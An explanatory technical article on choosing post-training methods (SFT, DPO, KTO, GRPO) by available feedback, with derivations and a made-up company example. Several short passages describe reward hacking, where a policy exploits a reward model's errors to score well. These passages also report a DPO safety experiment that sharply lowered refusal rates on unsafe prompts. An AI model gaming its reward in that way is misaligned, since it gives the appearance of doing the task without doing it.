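# Choosing an alignment method for a language model by the feedback available

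## Kinds of feedback and how a model is trained on them

In pretraining, developers train a large language model on a very large collection of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining. Researchers call this later training post-training, and also alignment when its purpose is to bring the model's behavior closer to what people want.

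Post-training depends on feedback, a record or rule that separates better responses from worse ones. Developers can rarely choose it freely. A firm with a support chat has thumbs-up clicks, a firm that pays annotators has comparisons, and a team working on mathematics or code can often use a program to check the answer. Each kind suits different training methods. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on comparisons of two responses, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on individual responses labeled good or bad. When a program can check the outcome, the usual choices are Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the responses that pass the check and trains the model to reproduce them.

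### From imitation to judgment

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Only the data differ, because every example is now a request followed by an answer. After SFT, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris.

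SFT raises the probability of one text for each prompt. It gives the model no examples of responses to avoid, and somebody has to write the good ones. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that people and AI models both find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The stages after SFT therefore train mostly on judgments of responses written by the model or a similar one. Many of these stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, receives scores and shifts toward the responses that scored well.

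The mix of stages has changed quickly. According to the RLHF Book, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 demonstrations, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million demonstrations and a million comparisons, followed by a small final stage of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek R1 made reinforcement learning on checkable problems the main stage. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's share fell from 67% to 7%.

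### The shared objective

DPO, KTO and GRPO have different formulas, but all three build on one objective from reinforcement learning. Stating it takes a few terms.

The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, usually the SFT model, and serves as the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved. A reward, $r(x, y)$, is a number that scores a response. It may come from a program that checks the outcome, and is then called a verifiable reward. Otherwise it usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on human or AI judgments to score any response.

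Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard way to build a reward model. The developer takes the SFT model, adds a layer that outputs a single number, and fits it to annotators' comparisons. The fit assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

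Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

With a reward in hand, the objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

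The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the policy. The second, the KL penalty, is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that were unlikely under the reference. If the policy gives a response a probability of 20% and the reference gave it 5%, the difference for that response is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Training programs estimate the divergence by sampling responses, computing their log-probabilities under both models and subtracting (Lambert, *Lecture 10*).

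The larger $\beta$ is, the more strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 10$, the better response gets 52% of the probability, up from 50%. With $\beta = 1$ it gets 73%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ over 99.9%. Nobody has found a setting that suits every case. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers who run DPO through the company's interface, recommends starting at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, but uses 0.1 in its worked example.

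The penalty is needed mainly because a reward model is only an estimate, dependable only for responses like those in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues want the policy to keep producing such responses. They also credit the penalty with keeping responses varied, since training without it might settle on a single high-scoring answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that without the penalty, the policy may also stop writing grammatical text.

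*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not in what direction. For the penalty to guarantee that reward hacking stays rare, the reference model must seldom do it and the policy must stay close to the reference model.

With verifiable rewards, many developers now leave the penalty out. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the full objective and then sets $\beta$ to zero. A widely used open-source tool from Hugging Face also sets it to zero by default, and its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, cites several studies that found the term unnecessary for GRPO. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models among the recent systems trained without it. When his own group trained agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the group settled on zero. He adds that verifiable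 rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, so the practice doesn't justify dropping the penalty when the reward is a learned estimate.

### Five kinds of record

Suppose a software company has an assistant that answers product questions and writes database queries. The company has 5,000 annotator comparisons, 2,500 rated replies (2,000 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down) and 1,000 query tasks with known results. It has also launched a new product line, for which it has only customers' prompts. Its starting model has already gone through SFT, so it doesn't need demonstrations to begin with, but the table includes one for comparison. All the records are made up.

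| Kind of feedback | Prompt | Stored response | Stored judgment or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | How do I export a report as CSV? | Open the report, choose Share, then Export, and pick CSV. | None; the response serves as a model answer |
| Preference pair | Can I get back a dashboard I deleted? | A: Yes. Open Trash, select the dashboard and choose Restore. B: Recovery may be possible in some cases. Please see the documentation. | A is better than B |
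| Unpaired label | Why is my report empty? | Check the date filter. New reports cover today only. | Thumbs up |
| Task with a checkable outcome | Write a query that counts the orders placed in March. | None | Run the query on the test database; the result must be 1,284 |
| Bare prompt | How do I connect the forecasting module to my sales data? | None | None |

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for its training library TRL, shows records in much the same form and matches them to training programs. The SFT program takes demonstrations, the DPO program takes preference pairs, and the KTO program takes unpaired labels or pairs. The GRPO program takes only prompts, because the developer supplies the scoring rule separately as a function. A checkable task and a bare prompt look nearly alike as stored data, and the practical difference is whether anyone can write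 that function.

A demonstration gives one acceptable response in full. It does not show which other responses would also be acceptable, so a correct answer in different words and a wrong answer both count only as text that differs from the example.

A preference pair records which response the annotator preferred, but not how good either one is. The annotator who chose A in the table may have thought both replies poor. Lambert notes that in real data the chosen answer is often only the better of those available. More pairs do not help, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of −5 and −6. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless for the objective above, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves the best policy unchanged. It does matter when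 a developer splits pairs into separate good and bad labels, since, as Hugging Face warns, both responses in a pair can be good, or both bad.

Pairs also don't record how much better the winner was. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two candidate models and three prompts. One model corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. The other has better spelling and style on the remaining two, an improvement worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no method restricted to such comparisons can always identify the most preferred model. In principle, a reward model can infer the strength of a preference from how often annotators agree, but most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, and annotators can agree just as unanimously about a spelling mistake as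 about dangerous advice.

Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and annotators reported that the extra question added 6 to 10% to the time per item. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. The test favors the first model because it had to predict the same kind of figure it was trained on. The payments were also hypothetical, but the proof does not depend on them or on the test.

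An unpaired label is a rough judgment of a single reply, recording whether someone found it good enough. An adequate reply and an excellent one get the same thumbs up, and the label doesn't show whether a different reply would have pleased the user more. But Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such labels as more abundant than preference pairs, and cheaper and faster to collect.

Pairs and labels apply only to the texts they were collected for, so when the company's policy changes during training and writes a new reply, none of the 2,500 ratings covers it. A checker can run and score any query the policy writes, including new ones. A reward model can score new text too, and developers use one partly to extend annotators' comparisons to responses that no annotator has read, but its scores are still predictions of what annotators would have chosen.

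Writing a checker takes some care even in mathematics. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on problems with known answers and checked its answers with software that treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, since exact text matching would have marked some right answers wrong. They left out problems that ask for a proof, which answer matching cannot easily verify, and multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option without any useful reasoning. A checker also scores only what it tests, so a query that returns 1,284 passes even if it is slow, unreadable or right only by luck on the test data.

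A prompt on its own provides the least information. The company can learn what customers ask from the questions about its new product line, but it must get any signal about answer quality from another source, such as the model's own outputs, another model or new annotation.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

In offline training, the policy learns from responses collected beforehand, while in online training it learns from responses sampled from the current policy at every step. In semi-online training, which lies between them, the developer periodically refreshes the responses with a recent copy of the policy. Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish the three by the number of policy updates between refreshes, which is one in online training and 5 to 100 in their semi-online runs. Offline training never refreshes the responses.

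The company can use its comparisons and ratings offline as they are. Its query tasks allow any of the three, because the checker can score responses as the policy produces them. To train online on product questions, the company would first have to build a reward model from the 5,000 comparisons or find a human or AI judge to score new replies during training.

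## Learning from preference pairs

The software company can fit a reward model to its 5,000 comparisons and then run reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, or it can train the policy on them directly with DPO. Both methods use the Bradley-Terry model, and DPO's formula follows from it in a few steps of algebra.

### Fitting a reward model

Call the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$, for winner and loser. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with the Bradley-Terry formula, the developer adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to minimize the average over all pairs of

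$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the question about the deleted dashboard, the annotator preferred the specific reply A to the vague reply B. If the reward model initially scores A at 0 and B at 1, it assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 27%, and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 2 for A and 0 for B, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Widening A's lead further always lowers the loss a little more.

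The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single score per response explains everyone's choices. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two ways this assumption fails. Choices can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Annotators can also disagree with one another, and identifying what each group of annotators wants requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairs. DPO uses the same model, so it has both problems.

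### Deriving the DPO loss

The standard pipeline puts the reward model's score into the objective from the previous section (average reward minus the KL penalty) and uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that maximizes this objective. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the search by using a known formula for the best policy. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the full derivation, which has four main steps.

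**The best policy.** Let $g_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be a response's gain, the change in its log-probability from the reference model to the policy $\pi$. The gain is negative if the response has become less likely. For one prompt, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta\, g_\pi(y)$ over the policy's responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $g_\pi(y) - r(x,y)/\beta$. Now define

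$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. The quantity to minimize then equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The first term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, and the second does not depend on the policy, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

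The earlier example had two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. In that case $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86$, so the better response has a probability of $0.5e / 1.86$, or 73%. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute.

**The reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, g_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

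In the example, the better response has a reward of $\log(0.73/0.5) + \log 1.86 = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1$, as it should.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same term, $\beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards, so this term cancels. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that a program can compute.

**The loss.** Putting the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the annotators' choices, exactly as for a reward model, gives

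$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, g_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the dataset, where $g_\theta$ is the gain under $\pi_\theta$. The difference inside the parentheses is the margin. Each pair requires four numbers, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model, and the model generates no text during training. The term $\beta\, g_\theta(y)$ does the job of the reward model's score, so Rafailov and colleagues call it an implicit reward. They prove that the substitution costs no generality under mild assumptions, because every reward function can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt.

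Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs the policy still ranks wrongly count most. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this factor, the model's text could degenerate. They also wanted the pairs to come from the reference model. When a public dataset came from another model, they first ran SFT on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

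### A worked example

Log-probabilities that use natural logarithms are in nats, so a response that gains 1 nat becomes $e$ (about 2.72) times as likely. The table shows one pair at the start of training and two possible results, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0.693 |
| Result 1 | +2 nats (7.4 times as likely) | −3 nats (0.05 times as likely) | 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 | 0.474 |
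| Result 2 | −4 nats (0.018 times as likely) | −9 nats (0.00012 times as likely) | 0.1 × (−4 + 9) = 0.5 | 0.474 |

The first result is what the developer wanted. In the second, the policy has become far less likely to write the preferred response, yet the loss is the same because it depends only on the gap between the two changes. The weight on the next training step is also the same in both cases, at 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. A small change in the model is enough to cause this drop, since a 100-token response loses 4 nats if each token becomes about 4% less likely on average.

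### Likelihood displacement

Training on preference pairs can reduce the loss while making the preferred responses less likely on average. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Since probabilities sum to one, the lost probability must go to other responses. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

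They produced both kinds with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply.

The paper's explanation starts with the vector that a language model stores for each token. A token becomes more probable as its vector lines up better with the model's internal state. Training on this pair moves the state in the direction given by subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No". The subtraction removes most of what the two words have in common, and the remaining direction may favor a word with the opposite meaning.

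For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) from the model's internal vectors. The score is $S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$, where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a subset's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost, while in subsets with low scores the preferred responses became more likely. The number of characters or words two responses shared did not predict the effect.

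The damage was largest in a safety experiment. Researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO to make the model refuse more often. The model already refused most of the time, so on over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, and DPO trained it to prefer one refusal to the other. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In the same experiment, Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

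Displacement is common but often harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many general assistants, where a question usually has many acceptable answers. In mathematics only a few responses are correct, so there are few good responses for the displaced probability to move to. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) connects this with several earlier findings that DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

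### Attempts to prevent it

The most direct remedy is to remove the pairs that cause it. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but beyond that the rate dropped again. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, also prevented the drop, though it increased refusals less than filtering did. Filtering this strictly would leave the company 250 to 750 of its 5,000 comparisons, but a dataset with fewer near-identical pairs should need less filtering.

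Other researchers keep the pairs and change the loss. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several such changes on Pythia-410M, a small model, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. They measured how much the log-probability of the preferred responses changed:

| Method | What it changes | Preferred responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | −11.9 |
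| Extended SFT, then DPO | The starting model | −12.2 |
| DPO-Shift | Scales the rejected term for all pairs alike | −10.6 |
| Cal-DPO | Pulls the implicit rewards toward a fixed target | +1.0 |
| Gate-DPO | Shrinks the rejected term once that response is already unlikely | +1.2 to +1.3 |

Gate-DPO, their own method, is based on the observation that lowering the probability of an already improbable response teaches the model little and tends to shift the freed probability to the responses that were already most likely. Unrelated responses lost 27.6 nats under plain DPO, but only 1.4 to 3.9 nats with the gate. The gate also reduced the gap between preferred and rejected responses from 14.5 nats to between 8.5 and 8.9. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean worse answers, and the gated models did well when judges compared their responses. However, the test comparing all these methods used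 only the 410-million-parameter model.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the KL penalty. Let $t$ be a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The KL divergence adds up $t \log t$ over responses, weighted by the reference probabilities, and $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, about 0.37, rather than at 1. This is harmless if the penalty covers every response. But they prove that the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy for that second problem cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its reference probability.

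SquaredPO instead uses $\frac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. This divides $\beta$ by $t$, so the term for a response grows quickly as the response becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the preferred response unchanged, DPO reaches a margin of 0.5 when the rejected response has fallen to 0.7% of its reference probability. SquaredPO reaches that margin at about 27%, so the pressure to lower the probability further weakens much earlier.

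Both losses were tested by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. After one, two and four passes through the data, the DPO model beat the original in 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7% of comparisons. The SquaredPO model, trained with settings chosen for DPO, stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it avoided the deterioration but barely improved on the original. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that stopping after one pass avoids much of the harm without changing the loss function.

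In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) combine several of these ideas. Their loss directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred response, penalizes very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected response, and stops widening the gap between the two responses' probabilities once it is large enough. The penalty helps preserve the correct grammar and partly correct reasoning that rejected responses often contain. They report better results than DPO on two chat benchmarks with models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

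Displacement still has no standard fix. Lambert writes that its practical effect is not well known, though it may partly explain why online methods can outperform DPO. Checking for it takes little extra computation, because the DPO program already computes the preferred response's log-probability under both models. If the difference keeps falling, the developer can sample some responses to see which ones have become more likely.

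### IPO, SimPO and ORPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses overfitting. The DPO loss falls as the margin grows, without limit. If annotators always choose A over B, the best-fitting difference in reward is infinite, and the corresponding policy never writes B, whatever the value of $\beta$. With only one comparison per pair, as is usual, every pair looks unanimous. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that DPO also lacks the restraint that a separately trained reward model provides. IPO replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

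$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Here $g_\theta$ is again the gain over the reference model, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in DPO. The loss now penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry model. In a small artificial choice problem, IPO avoided the overfitting that DPO showed.

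Displacement can still occur under IPO. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5 nats, and both results in the worked example have exactly that gap, so both have an IPO loss of zero. In the comparison by Mouiche and Bahi, the log-probability of preferred responses still fell by 1.0 nat under IPO, far less than under DPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows another weakness of a fixed target. If the reference model favors the rejected response by more than the target, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still ranks the rejected response higher.

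Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) removes the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Call this average $\ell_\theta(y)$. It equals $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ divided by the number of tokens in $y$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap that the loss asks for. Dividing by length counters the tendency toward long-winded answers, and the average matches the measure that guides text generation more closely than DPO's implicit reward does. Afanasyev and Iov point out that the loss still depends only on a difference, so the preferred response can lose probability here too.

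Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) removes the need for a separate SFT stage and a reference model. Its loss adds an SFT loss on the preferred response to a term that compares the odds of the two responses, where the odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The model therefore learns to answer prompts and to favor preferred responses over rejected ones in a single stage of training. The SFT loss also raises the preferred response's probability, which counteracts displacement.

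### Which pairs are worth having

Lambert thinks the choice among these losses matters far less than the starting model and the data. The main studies of the data disagree about what to look for in a pair.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied one side of the pair at a time. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, used a reward model to rank them from best to worst, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. Their most sensitive test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline, here with a correction for length. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

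| Preferred response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the preferred response added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one changed the score by at most 2.9. In another test, the preferred responses stayed the same, and swapping in different rejected ones to change the gap in quality moved the score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, however, every combination of preferred and rejected responses left the model worse at following precise instructions than it was before DPO.

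The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of the data with pairs whose rejected response came from the model being trained. The score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In a small test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, since the model copied the examples. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model had learned that more headings are better. When both answers in each DPO pair had three headings, the average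 hardly changed. The experiment also shows that DPO can increase a preferred feature far beyond a useful level.

They then applied the idea to a full training recipe, again starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every preferred response and the weaker Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's response was better in 80.5% of pairs. They also prove, for a simplified classifier, that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. The difference between the better and the worse teacher points toward the correct classifier, and when the data have many dimensions, the teachers' errors rarely reinforce the student's own.

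Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the difference in quality between the two responses grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. The quality of the preferred response still had some effect, since the gain shrank to 2.1 points when that response came from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the model in training. Training on pairs that matched the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. The probabilities of both responses fell during that training, and the researchers suspect displacement. Both answers were much better than the policy's own, so lowering their probabilities suppressed good behavior.

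Both groups trained the same starting model, so the disagreement must come from the pairs and the tests. In the study by Pan and colleagues, the best responses were much better than the model's own, so the model could improve by copying them. SFT on those responses alone brought the AlpacaEval 2 score to 35.8, almost as high as DPO. Geng and colleagues mostly used preferred responses that were no better than the model's own. Copying such responses makes the model worse, and it can improve only by learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

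The choice of benchmark adds to the difference. In the study by Pan and colleagues, going from low-quality to the best preferred responses raised the mathematics score by only 1.1 points, compared with 10.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Scores for the three weak datasets of Geng and colleagues ranged from 15.8 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2, but their averages over all benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. The quality gaps in the study by Pan and colleagues may also all have been wide enough to be on the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. The two groups measured quality on different scales, so it is impossible to tell from the published figures whether they were.

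Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect responses much better than the preferred ones in the data, and they prove that DPO leaves the probability of a response unchanged if it never appears in the data. But their proof does not account for the fact that a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. DPO did change responses that were not in the data in two cases, the 81 headings and the sudden rise of "Yes", once in the intended direction and once against it.

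A developer can apply both studies' findings by pairing preferred responses at least as good as the model's own with clearly worse ones. According to Lambert, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently did this, using Qwen 3 32B for the preferred answers and Qwen 3 0.6B for the worse ones.

These studies had cheap labels from a reward model or from model size. Human labels cost more than generating another response, so a developer who pays annotators might generate many responses and choose carefully which pairs to send. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, derive a rule for choosing. They prove that with $n$ labels, and under regularity conditions, the DPO policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times

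$$\frac{1}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix $I$ describes which changes to the model's parameters alter its behavior most. $\Sigma_D$ describes how much information the selected pairs provide about each of those changes, and the dagger marks an inverse. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is large when the pairs provide little information about a change that strongly affects behavior, as when the two responses are nearly identical. A lower bound has the same form, so in this theory halving the trace helps about as much as doubling the number of labels. The exact rule requires the parameters of the best policy, which nobody knows in advance, so the method uses the reference model's parameters instead.

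In simulations, the rule did better than picking pairs at random. Picking responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model, which resembles the common practice of sampling two answers and comparing them, did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. Han and colleagues also trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons, and the pairs the rule selected gave more reward for the same distance from the reference model. In a test with Pythia-2.8B, training on the half of 160,800 dialogue pairs that the rule selected produced a higher win rate than training on an arbitrary half, as judged by GPT-4.1. Both models are small by current standards, and the language-model tests compared the rule only with arbitrary selection, not with choosing pairs by response quality or CHES score. The company has already paid for its 5,000 comparisons, so the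 rule could save it annotation costs only on the next batch.

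## Learning from separate good and bad labels

DPO cannot use the company's 2,500 rated replies because no two of them answer the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can, because it compares each reply with an estimated baseline. The loss on a good reply is low if the policy has raised the reply's probability by more than the baseline. The loss on a bad reply is low if the policy has raised its probability by less than the baseline or has lowered it.

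KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses of money. People measure an outcome from a reference point, react less and less to each further dollar, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain (2.25 times as strongly for the median person). Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training loss that also has a reference point, a curve that flattens on both sides of it, and separate weights for good and bad outputs. They concede that people almost certainly judge text differently from money, so the case for KTO depends more on experiments than on the psychology.

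### The KTO loss

The calculation starts from the gain $g_\theta(y)$, the same change in log-probability from the reference model to the policy that DPO uses. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which is the average gain of the policy's own responses. The loss depends on how far the response's gain lies from $z_0$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0-g_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

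averaged over the dataset. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ apply to good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") responses, and both are 1 by default. The function $\sigma$ is S-shaped, steepest at the reference point and nearly flat far from it. Kahneman and Tversky used a power function, which made training numerically unstable. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner and, as in DPO, tends to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

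At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every gain is 0, $z_0$ is 0 and every loss is 0.5. The table shows two responses later in training, with $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights set to 1.

| Response | Gain | Distance from $z_0$ in the right direction | Times $\beta$ | $\sigma$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +3 nats | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
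| Bad | −4 nats | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |

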